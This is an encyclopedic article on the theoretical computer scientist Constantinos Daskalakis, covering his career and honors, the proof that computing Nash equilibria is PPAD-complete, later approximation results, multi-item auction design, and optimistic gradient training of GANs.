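# Constantinos Daskalakis: career, research and work for Greek AI institutions

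## Education, academic career and honors

Constantinos Daskalakis (born 1981), known as Costis to friends and colleagues, is a Greek theoretical computer scientist and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can do and how long they need to do it, and Daskalakis has spent much of his career applying it to economics. As a graduate student, he proved with Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou that Nash equilibria are hard to compute. Economists use these equilibria to predict how people behave in games and markets, so the result also mattered outside computer science. In 2018 he won the Nevanlinna Prize, one of the highest honors in his field. His later research deals with auctions and the theory of machine learning. In Greece, he has taken part in the Archimedes research unit in Athens and the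 prime minister's advisory committee on AI.

Much of the interest of his career comes from that early theorem. If no computer can find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, there is little reason to expect a crowd of buyers and sellers to find one. Jackson wrote in *The Work of Constantinos Daskalakis*, an essay published by the International Mathematical Union, that in a practical sense "Nash equilibria do not always exist." Colleagues also mention the range of his later work. Éva Tardos, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Quanta Magazine for *A Poet of Computation Who Uncovers Distant Truths* (2018) that she could think of nobody else who had been "a leader and influencer in so many areas." Even allowing for the generosity of comments made when someone wins a prize, his publications on auctions, evolutionary trees, statistics and the training of neural networks support her point about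 range.

### From Athens to Berkeley

Daskalakis grew up in Athens. In junior high school he came second in the country in the mathematics Olympiad, and he later had the fifth-highest score in Greece on the technical university entrance exam, according to MIT News' *Computer science meets economics*. His score got him into the National Technical University of Athens, where he took the five-year course in electrical and computer engineering. The first half of the course covers subjects from the physics of electrical components to the most abstract questions about computation. Daskalakis recalled that once he knew he could write a complicated program, he wanted to do mathematics instead. He earned perfect marks in every class but one, which no student had done before in the university's nearly 200-year history, but Quanta Magazine also reported that he found most of the teaching uninspiring.

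A summer program in 2003 changed his direction. The Onassis Foundation had brought several well-known researchers to lecture on the relationship between computer science and economics. Papadimitriou, then a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke about the problem of computing a Nash equilibrium. He had worked on it for two decades and suspected that no fast method existed, but could not prove it. Daskalakis applied to Berkeley and other American universities, and visited Berkeley during his fifth year. Back in Greece, he wrote his undergraduate thesis on Nash equilibria in games whose players interact in a very regular network. The European Symposium on Algorithms, a research conference, accepted the resulting paper, which is unusual for undergraduate work. He finished his diploma in 2004, when the Greek economy was booming and most of his classmates were taking well-paid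 jobs.

He moved to Berkeley that autumn to begin a doctorate under Papadimitriou. Two definitions are enough to say what the dissertation was about.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player and possibly random, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to pick each move with probability one third, since no other strategy does better against such an opponent. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium, but his proof gives no practical way to find one.

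An algorithm runs in *polynomial time*, the standard meaning of "efficient", if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. For an input of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, which a computer can do almost instantly. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer to finish.

Papadimitriou had already given the problem to several of his most talented students, without success. He said that with Daskalakis it was "as impossible as ever", but they were at least "hitting new walls". By the summer of 2005 the two of them and Goldberg had a proof for games with four or more players, which they later extended to three. Daskalakis submitted his dissertation, *The complexity of Nash equilibria*, in 2008. Its main theorem is that finding an equilibrium is as hard as a whole class of problems for which computer scientists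 know no polynomial-time algorithm. The theorem rules out a fast method only if that class really is hard, as most experts believe, so MIT News went too far in writing that all the world's computers could not do the calculation within the lifetime of the universe for any but the simplest games.

### Microsoft Research and MIT

MIT offered Daskalakis a job during his last year at Berkeley. He put it off for a year to work as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research New England, in the Boston area, from 2008 to 2009. He described it as a year to "step back and think about what I want to do next" before the job made him busy. He joined the MIT faculty as an assistant professor in the summer of 2009, according to FORTH-ICS, a Greek computer science institute where he lectured.

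Notices about Daskalakis usually give two MIT affiliations. He holds his professorship in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS), which teaches students and promotes faculty. He also runs a research group at the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), where professors who do so have the title of principal investigator. Most of them, like him, hold their faculty post in a department. He has looser ties to two other MIT units, the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems and the Operations Research Center.

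Daskalakis has favored ambitious problems since his first years on the faculty. Matthew Weinberg, one of his earliest doctoral students and later a professor at Princeton, proposed improving the numerical factors in a paper he had just read. Daskalakis politely told him that they should be "a little bit more ambitious." They took on the design of auctions for several items at once, a problem on which economists had made almost no progress in 30 years, and had an answer by 2012.

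Daskalakis received tenure, which makes an appointment permanent, at the rank of associate professor. The MIT Research Laboratory of Electronics' page *Michael Watts*, about a colleague whom the department promoted at the same time, dates the promotion to July 1, 2015. *Constantinos Daskalakis*, the profile on the website of the Greek research unit Archimedes, describes him as becoming a "tenured Professor" that year, which is accurate only if "professor" includes associate professors. The same profile dates his full professorship to 2018.

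Daskalakis headed MIT's Theory of Computation Group from 2018 to 2022, according to MIT CSAIL's *Costis Daskalakis*. On July 1, 2022, he became the first Avanessians Professor, an endowed chair funded by a gift from MIT graduate Armen Avanessians. The chair is meant to provide extra support for his research and career, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Costis Daskalakis appointed inaugural Avanessians Professor* (2022). His web page still lists him as Avanessians Professor of Computer Science.

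Outside MIT, he has served on the scientific advisory board of the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at Berkeley and as an advisory editor of *Games and Economic Behavior*, a leading game theory journal.

### Honors

Daskalakis received at least five of his prizes, including the first two below, for the same theorem on Nash equilibria, presented either in a paper or in his dissertation.

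The earliest was the Game Theory and Computer Science Prize of the Game Theory Society, now better known as the Kalai Prize, which rewards work where the two fields meet. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou were its first winners, in 2008, for their 2006 paper "The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium". The three-person prize committee, led by the economist Ehud Kalai, praised the paper's "key conceptual and technical contributions" to a line of research that others had begun (Game Theory Society, 2008). The committee also liked that the paper gives researchers good reason to look for methods that work on important kinds of games, if no fast method works for all games.

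Daskalakis won the 2008 Doctoral Dissertation Award of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing. The $20,000 award goes each year to the best dissertation in computer science and engineering. The news came out in 2009, a few months before he started at MIT (MIT CSAIL, *Incoming PI Honored By ACM*). In Greece, the award made him better known than the theorem had. A blog post about it went viral, the president of Greece invited him to visit, and Greek television repeatedly showed documentaries about him. Tim Roughgarden, a fellow theorist, called him "basically a rock star in Greece." Daskalakis thinks this was because the financial crisis had just hit the country and people wanted evidence that Greece had a healthy and talented side as well as a corrupt one.

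Daskalakis's most prestigious honor was the Nevanlinna Prize, which he received in Rio de Janeiro on August 1, 2018, at age 37. The International Mathematical Union gave the prize every four years, at the International Congress of Mathematicians, for outstanding work on the mathematical side of computer science. It came with a gold medal and 10,000 euros. Earlier winners include Robert Tarjan, Leslie Valiant and Peter Shor. Candidates could not have turned 40 before January 1 of the congress year, so Daskalakis would have been too old by the next congress.

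The International Mathematical Union's citation honored Daskalakis "for transforming our understanding of the computational complexity of fundamental problems" in economics, and credited him with both efficient algorithms and proofs of what no efficient algorithm can do. The award recognized a wider range of work than his earlier ones. The union's longer citation starts with Nash equilibria, gives as much space to auctions, and also covers a proof about reconstructing evolutionary trees and work on a standard statistical method. Daskalakis found a reason why nobody had come up with a fast way to compute a Nash equilibrium. The union's news item, *Constantinos Daskalakis wins the Nevanlinna award* (2018), is less reliable on this point, since it describes the Nash equilibrium as an equation that he solved after mathematicians had tried for more than 60 years. A Nash equilibrium is not an equation.

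He was the tenth and last winner under that name. In 2018 the General Assembly of the International Mathematical Union asked for a prize with the same purpose, a new name and secure funding. The result was the IMU Abacus Medal, first awarded in 2022 and funded jointly by the University of Helsinki and the Simons Foundation, an American private funder of basic science. The union's page *IMU Abacus Medal* lists Daskalakis among the six members of the committee for the 2026 medal, which went to Shayan Oveis Gharan for work on the theory of algorithms.

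Also in 2018, the Simons Foundation named him a Simons Investigator in theoretical computer science. According to Archimedes, the award is meant to support "outstanding scientists in their most productive years" who also provide leadership to their field.

The dates of his two later ACM honors differ between sources because ACM labels an honor with one year and announces it in the next, as it had done with the dissertation award. The Grace Murray Hopper Award goes to a computer scientist for a single recent major technical or service contribution made by the age of 35. Daskalakis won it for showing that finding Nash equilibria is exactly as hard as finding Brouwer fixed points, a classic problem in mathematics. Archimedes dates the award to 2019, but ACM (2019) lists him as a 2018 recipient. ACM announced the award on May 8, 2019 and scheduled the presentation for June 15 in San Francisco.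 Michael J. Freedman also received the award that year, for unrelated work on distributed computer systems.

The second case is his ACM fellowship, the society's highest grade of membership, reserved for the top 1% of members. MIT CSAIL dates his election to 2023, but he belongs to the 2022 class of 57 fellows, which ACM announced on January 18, 2023, according to MIT EECS's *Six With Ties to MIT Honored as ACM Fellows*. The fellowship recognizes his work in algorithmic game theory, mechanism design (designing rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome), algorithms that read only a small part of their input, and the theory of machine learning. This range is closer to that of the Nevanlinna citation than to that of the Hopper Award.

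Daskalakis's work on Nash equilibria won the Outstanding Paper Prize of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (2011) and a Test of Time Award from ACM's electronic commerce group. His work on auctions with Weinberg and Yang Cai won a second Test of Time award, from the Foundations of Computer Science conference. His other honors include a Microsoft graduate fellowship (2007), a US National Science Foundation Career Award (2009), a Sloan Fellowship (2010), MIT's Spira Award for teaching (2011), a Microsoft faculty fellowship (2012), a Google faculty award (2017), the Bodossaki Foundation's award for young scientists (2019) and an MIT innovation fellowship (2019).

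## The proof that Nash equilibria are hard to compute

A penalty kick in football is a game small enough to solve by hand. The kicker shoots left or right and the goalkeeper dives left or right, with both sides named from the kicker's point of view. Suppose a shot never scores if the keeper guesses its side. If the keeper guesses wrong, a shot to the left always scores, but a shot to the right scores only half the time because this kicker is less accurate on that side.

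Let p be the probability that the kicker shoots left. If the keeper dives left, only shots to the right can score, so the chance of a goal is (1 − p)/2. If the keeper dives right, the chance is p. The keeper will choose the dive that gives the lower chance of a goal, so the kicker does best to make the two equal, which gives p = 1/3. Now let q be the probability that the keeper dives left. A shot to the left scores with probability 1 − q and a shot to the right with probability q/2, and the keeper makes these equal by choosing q = 2/3. One kick in three then scores, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The kicker shoots to the stronger side less often because the keeper dives that way more often.

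This game is easy to solve because it is *zero-sum*, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The kicker can ignore the keeper's plans and choose p to make the worst case as good as possible. Finding this p is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 how to solve linear programs in polynomial time.

Most games in economics are not zero-sum. Two firms that set prices can both gain or both lose, so preparing for the worst is no longer the best plan, and each firm's best price depends on the other's. If we knew which strategies each of two players used with positive probability, we could find the probabilities by solving linear equations, as with the penalty kick. But a player with n strategies has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets to use. The standard method for two players, the Lemke–Howson algorithm, searches more selectively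 and seems to be fast in practice. It still takes exponential time on some games, as Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou noted in the full journal version of their proof, *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009).

### Why NP-completeness does not fit

Computer scientists usually use a *reduction* to show that a problem is hard. A reduction quickly translates problem A into problem B, and quickly turns any solution of B back into a solution of A. A fast algorithm for B would then give one for A, so B is at least as hard as A. The class NP contains the search problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in the class reduces to it. The classic example is satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a given logical formula true, or reporting that there are none.

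The three authors also wrote a shorter account for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, again called *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*. It includes an argument by Nimrod Megiddo that finding an equilibrium is very unlikely to be NP-complete. If satisfiability could be reduced to finding an equilibrium, the reduction would turn any formula that no values make true into a game. That game would have an equilibrium, because every game does. Translating the equilibrium back would show that the formula has no solution, so the equilibrium would be a short, easily checked proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Complexity theorists consider the existence of such proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas almost as unlikely as P = NP.

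A problem about equilibria can be NP-complete if a solution may not exist. For example, some games have no equilibrium that uses a particular strategy, and deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete.

### The end of the line

In the early 1990s Papadimitriou got around this by sorting problems that always have a solution according to the argument that guarantees one. For Nash equilibria, the argument uses a fact about directed graphs, which are sets of points, called vertices, joined by arrows. If no vertex has more than one arrow in or more than one arrow out, the graph consists of separate paths and loops. A vertex with an arrow out and none in starts a path, and in a finite graph that path must end at another vertex.

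The input to the *end of the line* problem is a pair of small circuits, S and P, that each take an n-bit label and return another. The labels are the vertices of a graph, and an arrow runs from x to y if S gives y as the successor of x and P gives x as the predecessor of y. The label made of n zeros starts a path, and the task is to find any other vertex where a path starts or ends.

Checking an answer takes only a few runs of the circuits. Finding one can take far longer, because n-bit labels give 2ⁿ vertices. With 100-bit labels, the graph has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ vertices, even if the two circuits fit in a small file. A computer that followed the path at a billion steps per second could need 40 trillion years.

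*PPAD*, short for "polynomial parity argument for directed graphs", is the class of search problems that reduce to end of the line. A problem in PPAD is *PPAD-complete* if end of the line also reduces to it. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

Nobody has proved that PPAD is hard, and a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP. Researchers believe it is hard partly because decades of attempts to find fast algorithms have failed. They have also proved that any method that only evaluates the function it is given, without using how the function works, needs exponential time. Cryptographers have shown that PPAD is hard if certain encryption problems are. The three researchers wrote in their magazine article that their confidence was "necessarily a little weaker" than for NP-complete problems.

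### From fixed points to games

The proof that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete has two halves, and both use Brouwer's fixed point theorem. L.E.J. Brouwer proved that a continuous function from a solid square, disc or cube to itself leaves at least one point in place. For example, rotating a disc leaves its center in place.

Nash's own proof supplies much of the easier half, which shows that finding an equilibrium is no harder than end of the line. He defined a function that shifts each player's probabilities toward strategies that beat the player's current average. A strategy's gain g is how much more than the average it would earn, or 0 if it would earn less. Its probability x becomes (x + g)/(1 + G), where G is the sum of all the player's gains. Suppose the kicker and the keeper each start by choosing left and right with probability 1/2. Shooting left would score half the time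 and shooting right a quarter of the time, for an average of 3/8. Left therefore has a gain of 1/8, and its probability rises to (1/2 + 1/8)/(1 + 1/8) = 5/9. At an equilibrium no strategy beats the average, so the probabilities stay the same. The fixed points of the function are exactly the equilibria.

An approximate fixed point can then be found by following a path. In two dimensions, the method divides a square into tiny triangles and colors each corner red, yellow or blue according to the direction in which the function moves it. A triangle with all three colors marks an approximate fixed point, because a continuous function can move three neighboring points in conflicting directions only if it barely moves them. The path enters the square through a triangle side with one red and one yellow end, and continues through other red-yellow sides. If a triangle's third corner is red or yellow,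 it has exactly one other red-yellow side, through which the path leaves. After a small adjustment, the square's boundary has only one red-yellow side, so the path cannot leave the square. It also cannot enter the same triangle twice, so it must eventually stop in a triangle whose third corner is blue.

The harder half of the proof goes the other way and reduces end of the line to games. Papadimitriou had already reduced end of the line to finding a fixed point in a three-dimensional cube, and the new proof starts from a simplified version of that problem. This version divides the cube into 2³ⁿ small cubes, and a function moves the center of each in one of four directions, which cancel out only where all four meet. The direction is the same in most of the cube. The other three directions occur in thin tubes that follow the paths of the graph, so all four meet only where a path ends.

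Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou then built games that do arithmetic. They used *graphical games*, in which the players are connected in a network and each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbors. Every player chooses between "stop" and "go", and the probability of "go" stands for a number between 0 and 1.

Multiplication takes four players. The inputs are X and Y, the probabilities that players x and y go, and the output is Z, the probability that player z goes. The fourth player, w, mediates between them. If w stops, w earns 1 whenever x and y both go, for an average of X·Y. If w goes, w earns 1 whenever z goes, for an average of Z. Player z earns a payoff for doing the opposite of w.

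- If Z were greater than X·Y, w would go, so z would stop. Then Z would be 0, which is not greater than X·Y.
- If Z were less than X·Y, w would stop, so z would go. Then Z would be 1, which is not less than X·Y.

The only remaining possibility is Z = X·Y, so the players multiply correctly in any equilibrium. Other payoffs make players add, subtract and compare, so a large enough network can compute the function on the cube. Three players represent the coordinates of a point, and the network computes where the function sends that point. Further payoffs make the three players match the result, so in equilibrium the point must be a fixed point.

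A network player can output 1 when one number is larger than another and 0 when it is smaller, but its output cannot be fixed when the two are equal. If a comparator gave 1 for inputs below one half and 0 for all others, and its output were connected to its own input, no value would be consistent. The game would then have no equilibrium, which contradicts Nash's theorem. The proof therefore computes the function at 41³ = 68,921 points close together and averages the results. When the point of interest is well inside the cube, the comparisons can fail at no more than 5,043 of these points, too few to spoil the average.

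The last step reduces the number of players. An ordinary payoff table for n players with two strategies each has n·2ⁿ entries, too many to write out for a network of thousands. Building on earlier work by Goldberg and Papadimitriou, the proof has a few "lawyers" play on behalf of the network's players, their "clients". On each move, a lawyer chooses one client and one of that client's two strategies, and how often the lawyer picks "go" for a client gives the client's probability. Clients who interact, or who affect the same third client, need different lawyers. A lawyer might neglect clients who bring low payoffs, so the lawyers also play a high-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors that makes them choose every client equally often.

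The first version of the proof, in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (September 26, 2005), covers games with four or more players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to three-player games, and so did Daskalakis and Papadimitriou with a different proof, according to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007).

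The two-player case looked easier, and some earlier papers, including precursors of the proof, had conjectured that it had a polynomial-time algorithm. A few months later Chen and Deng proved that this case is also PPAD-complete. They noticed that the network only needs to multiply variables by constants, never by each other. In the multiplication game, w's payoff depends on what x and y do together, so x and y need separate lawyers. Without that game, every payoff is a sum of separate contributions from neighbors, so players like x and y can share a lawyer, and two lawyers are enough.

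### Exact and approximate equilibria

A two-player game with whole-number payoffs always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions. Nash gave a three-player game whose only equilibria involve irrational numbers, which a computer cannot write out in full. For three or more players, the theorem therefore concerns approximate equilibria. The input includes an allowed error ε, and the output must be a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy. In the original proof, ε is exponentially small in the size of the game.

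An exact equilibrium is also an approximate one, so the exact problem is at least as hard. It may be much harder, because an approximate equilibrium can be far from any exact one. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is complete for FIXP, a class of exact fixed-point problems that appears to be considerably harder than PPAD. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (November 2026) still relies on that result and on the PPAD-completeness of two-player games.

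### Coarser approximations

Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed that the problem remains hard even when the error need not be exponentially small. In two-player games with n strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for an error of 1/n, or one over any fixed power of n. Their result did not settle the case of a constant error, such as 0.01 for games of every size.

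Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta had shown in 2003 that the problem is easier when the allowed error is constant. If each player replaces an equilibrium strategy with a random sample of about (log n)/ε² moves from it, the result can still be an approximate equilibrium. An algorithm can therefore try all the small samples in time n^(O(log n/ε²)), which theorists call *quasi-polynomial*. At n = 100, n^(log₂ n) is about 2 × 10¹³, compared with 10³⁰ for 2ⁿ. The algorithm is still impractical, since 1/ε² is 10,000 for an error of 0.01. But Chen, Deng and Teng pointed out in *Computing Nash Equilibria* (2006) that it makes PPAD-completeness unlikely for constant errors. If the constant-error problem were PPAD-complete, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

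Daskalakis proved in 2011 that finding an approximate equilibrium in two-player games is PPAD-hard when the allowed error is a constant fraction of the payoff, rather than a fixed amount. In a game where a player never earns more than 0.01, a fixed (additive) error of 0.05 allows any behavior, while a relative error still limits what the player can do. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) lists his result alongside those for additive error.

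Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that for some constant additive error, any algorithm needs roughly n^(log n) time, so the 2003 algorithm is close to the best possible. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD, which is that end of the line takes close to 2ᵐ time, where m is the size of the circuits. This is a stronger assumption than the hardness of PPAD, and Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, thought it "far from clear" whether to believe it.

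Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger errors. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou found a simple one for an error of 1/2. One player picks any strategy i, the opponent picks a best reply j, and the first player picks a best reply k to j. The first player then plays i and k half the time each, and the opponent always plays j. Each player is making a best reply at least half the time, so neither can gain more than 1/2 by switching strategies. Better algorithms brought the error down to 0.34 by 2009 and to 1/3 by 2023. In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095. Rubinstein's hardness proof covers only a much smaller, unspecified error, and nobody knows where between that error and 0.3095 the problem becomes hard.

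Other results from 2026 mostly add to the evidence of hardness. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied games with more players. The basic polynomial-time guarantee for k players is an error of 1 − 1/k, which is 0.9 for ten players. At an error of 1, any choice of strategies qualifies. They proved that, if ETH for PPAD holds, no fixed error below 1 can be achieved in polynomial time for every number of players. Two OpenAI models, GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol, helped them work out the argument and shorten it.

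In September 2026, OpenAI also reported a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015) proposed in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* The conjecture is, roughly, that even nearly satisfying most of the players in a large network game is as hard as end of the line. In April, Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) still had to assume it to show that a kind of market equilibrium is hard to approximate.

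In October 2026, OpenAI and Claude, Anthropic's model, each reported an algorithm for satisfiability fast enough to refute the original exponential time hypothesis. Deng and colleagues explained that these algorithms save too little time to contradict the PPAD version. Still, the algorithms are some reason to trust the PPAD version less, since theorists had modeled it on the original. The 2006 theorem does not depend on either hypothesis.

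### What the theorem means for economics

Daskalakis and colleagues summed up the economic lesson as "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." If buyers and sellers quickly reached equilibrium in every game, simulating them would be a fast algorithm for finding equilibria, and no such algorithm exists if PPAD is hard. This is a good argument against using Nash equilibrium as a prediction for all games. Jackson's remark that equilibria do not always exist in practice is fair if it is read as a claim about some games rather than all of them.

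The argument is much weaker for any particular market. The theorem concerns the worst case, and the games in the proof are elaborate networks built to simulate circuits. Nobody has shown that real markets resemble them. Some large classes of games are easy to solve, including zero-sum games and, as Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved, two-player games with random payoffs. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found a polynomial-time method for approximate equilibria of *anonymous* games with a limited number of strategies. In these games, players care how many others choose each strategy but not who they are, which is roughly true of traffic congestion and many markets. The theorem also concerns how computing time grows as games get larger, so it doesn't prevent anyone from solving a model with two firms and five possible prices.

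Hard games also occur outside rare, exceptional cases. Chen and colleagues showed that adding a little random noise to the payoffs does not make two-player games easy to solve in general, unless PPAD has efficient randomized algorithms. Lecture slides by Daskalakis, posted by Fondation Hadamard (2017), list a 2014 result that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in games that are almost zero-sum.

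Another objection is that real people do not pursue tiny gains, so a market might stop at an approximate equilibrium. Rubinstein's theorem is only a partial answer, because it may cover only errors far smaller than any a trader would notice.

Some of the best support for the economic conclusion needs no assumption about PPAD. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved limits on how quickly players can find an equilibrium by interacting without a central coordinator. Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein later extended this kind of result to approximate equilibria. In some games with two actions per player, the players must exchange an exponential amount of information for most of them to get within a constant error of their best reply. Real traders are closer to this situation than to a computer with the whole payoff table in memory, because they know their own payoffs but not everyone else's.

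## Research at MIT on auctions and machine learning

Like traders who know only their own payoffs, sellers don't know what each buyer is willing to pay. If they did, they could charge exactly that, but buyers have good reason not to tell them. In his first years at MIT, Daskalakis worked on how to sell when the seller knows only the probability of each price a buyer might be willing to pay. He later returned to equilibria, in games whose players are neural networks, and also worked on learning from flawed data.

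### Selling more than one item

In 1981 Roger Myerson showed how to maximize a seller's expected revenue from a single item. Suppose a buyer's value for the item is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The buyer accepts a price p with probability 1 − p, so the seller earns p(1 − p) on average, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 1/2. Myerson proved that no lottery, haggling procedure or other mechanism earns more on average.

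With several bidders, Myerson's auction converts each bid v into a *virtual value*, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F(v) is the probability that the bidder's value is below v and f is the probability density. The bidder with the highest virtual value wins, unless all the virtual values are negative, in which case the seller keeps the item. Some distributions need an extra smoothing step. In the example, the virtual value is 2v − 1, which is negative below 1/2, so the best auction is an ordinary second-price auction with a minimum bid of 1/2. With two bidders, the minimum bid raises average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12.

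If the single buyer is also offered a second item, with an independent value that is again uniform between 0 and 1, selling each item at 1/2 earns 0.50 in total. Selling only the pair, at a price of about 0.816, earns more, about 0.544, because the sum of two values varies less, relative to its size, than either value alone. The best menu offers either item for 2/3 or both for about 0.862, and earns about 0.549.

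Myerson's method does not extend to this case because it relies on ranking buyers from lowest to highest value. With one item, the seller mainly has to stop buyers from pretending that their value is slightly lower. With two items, a buyer with values 0.9 and 0.3 ranks neither above nor below a buyer with values 0.3 and 0.9, and buyers can lie in many more ways.

The best menu may even include a lottery. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2014), in *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist*, solved a case in which item A is worth between 4 and 16 to the buyer and item B between 4 and 7. The seller should offer both items for 12, or item B plus a 50% chance of item A for 8. The lottery brings in some buyers who would not pay 12. Anyone who values A above 8 still prefers to buy both, since the lottery would give them only a 50% chance of getting A.

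In *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (2012), Yang Cai, Daskalakis and Matthew Weinberg gave an algorithm, rather than a formula, for computing the best auction with many bidders and items. A bidder's *type* is the list of that bidder's values. A full description of an auction specifies who gets what for every combination of types, and ten bidders with 100 possible types each have 10²⁰ combinations. The researchers used a shorter description, the *reduced form*, which gives each type's chance of winning each item, averaged over what the other bidders might report. For the same ten bidders, it covers only 1,000 types. Revenue and a bidder's gain from lying about their type are linear functions of these chances and the prices, so a linear program can search for the best reduced form.

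Some reduced forms give bidders higher chances of winning than any auction can deliver. Suppose two bidders want one item, and each independently has a high value with probability 1/2. If every high-value bidder had a 90% chance of winning, a high-value bidder would have to win 90% of auctions, but only 75% of auctions have one.

Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg proved that the linear program can detect impossible promises using an algorithm for a simpler task. That algorithm takes a weight for each way of assigning an item to a bidder and finds the allocation with the largest total weight. This is ordinary algorithm design, because nobody can lie about the weights. The best auction also resembles Myerson's. It converts reported values into virtual values, with some randomness, and allocates the items to maximize the total virtual value.

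For some auctions, finding the largest total is NP-hard. The same researchers addressed this problem in *Reducing Revenue to Welfare Maximization* (2013). If an algorithm always finds at least half of the largest total, their method turns it into an auction that earns at least half of the highest possible revenue, apart from a small error.

An algorithm can find a good menu without giving much insight into why it is the best. For sales to a single buyer, Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos found a way to prove that a menu is the best, using *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving mass from one place to another as efficiently as possible. Their paper appeared in *Econometrica* in 2017.

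The idea is easiest to see with one item. Let u(v) be the surplus of a buyer with value v, the expected value of what the buyer receives minus the payment. Average revenue equals u(1) + u(0) minus twice the average of u. We can picture this as one unit of positive mass at value 1, another at value 0, and two units of negative mass spread evenly between them.

- Move the unit at 1 onto the negative mass between 1/2 and 1. Surplus cannot rise faster than value, so this part of the revenue is at most the average distance moved, which is 1/4.
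- Move the unit at 0 onto the negative mass between 0 and 1/2. Surplus never falls as value rises, so this part adds nothing.

Therefore, no mechanism can earn more than 1/4, the revenue from a price of 1/2. With more items, the mass lies in a square or a higher-dimensional box, and the rules for moving it are more complicated. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the lowest transport cost still equals the highest revenue, so every optimal mechanism can be proved optimal in this way.

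They used the method to study when a seller should offer the items only as a single bundle. Suppose the items' values are independent and uniformly distributed between c and c + 1. For any number of items, selling only the bundle is best if c is large enough. But for any fixed c, it stops being best once there are enough items.

These results are some way from practical use. The seller must know the distribution of values, and the best design can be very sensitive to its details, as Jackson pointed out. The 2012 algorithm's running time grows with the number of types, and a bidder with ten possible values for each of 20 items has 10²⁰ types. The transport method covers only one buyer and works best for checking a guess. *A Tale of Two Monopolies* (2025) notes that there is "no general recipe available" for finding the optimal mechanism from scratch. The gain from the optimal mechanism can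 also be small. In the example with two uniform items, selling only the bundle earns 99% of the maximum revenue. Daskalakis has since worked on simpler auctions that come close to the best revenue, and on auctions designed from samples of buyers' values.

### Training models against each other

In a *min-max problem*, one side picks values to lower a quantity and the other picks values to raise it. Machine learning researchers encountered such problems in *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), a leading way to generate images in the late 2010s. In a GAN, one neural network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The usual way to train a network is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes its parameters a little in the direction that most improves its score. With two competing networks, the parameters often cycle instead of settling.

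The function f(x, y) = xy shows the problem. One player picks x to lower f and the other picks y to raise it, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. With a step size of 1/2, a gradient step replaces x with x − y/2 and y with y + x/2, both at once. Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.25, or about 1.12. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but does not stop it.

In *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017), Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues used a correction that Alexander Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan had proposed in 2013. Each player doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one. In effect, each player guesses that the gradient will change again by as much as it just did, and so responds to the opponent's expected next position. In the table, both methods start at (1, 0) with the same ordinary gradient step.

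| Step | Gradient: (x, y) | Distance from (0, 0) | Optimistic: (x, y) | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1) | 1.25 | (0.5, 1) | 1.12 |
| 3 | (0.25, 1.38) | 1.40 | (−0.25, 1) | 1.03 |
| 4 | (−0.44, 1.5) | 1.56 | (−0.75, 0.5) | 0.90 |
| 8 | (−2.06, −1.31) | 2.44 | (0.31, −0.25) | 0.40 |

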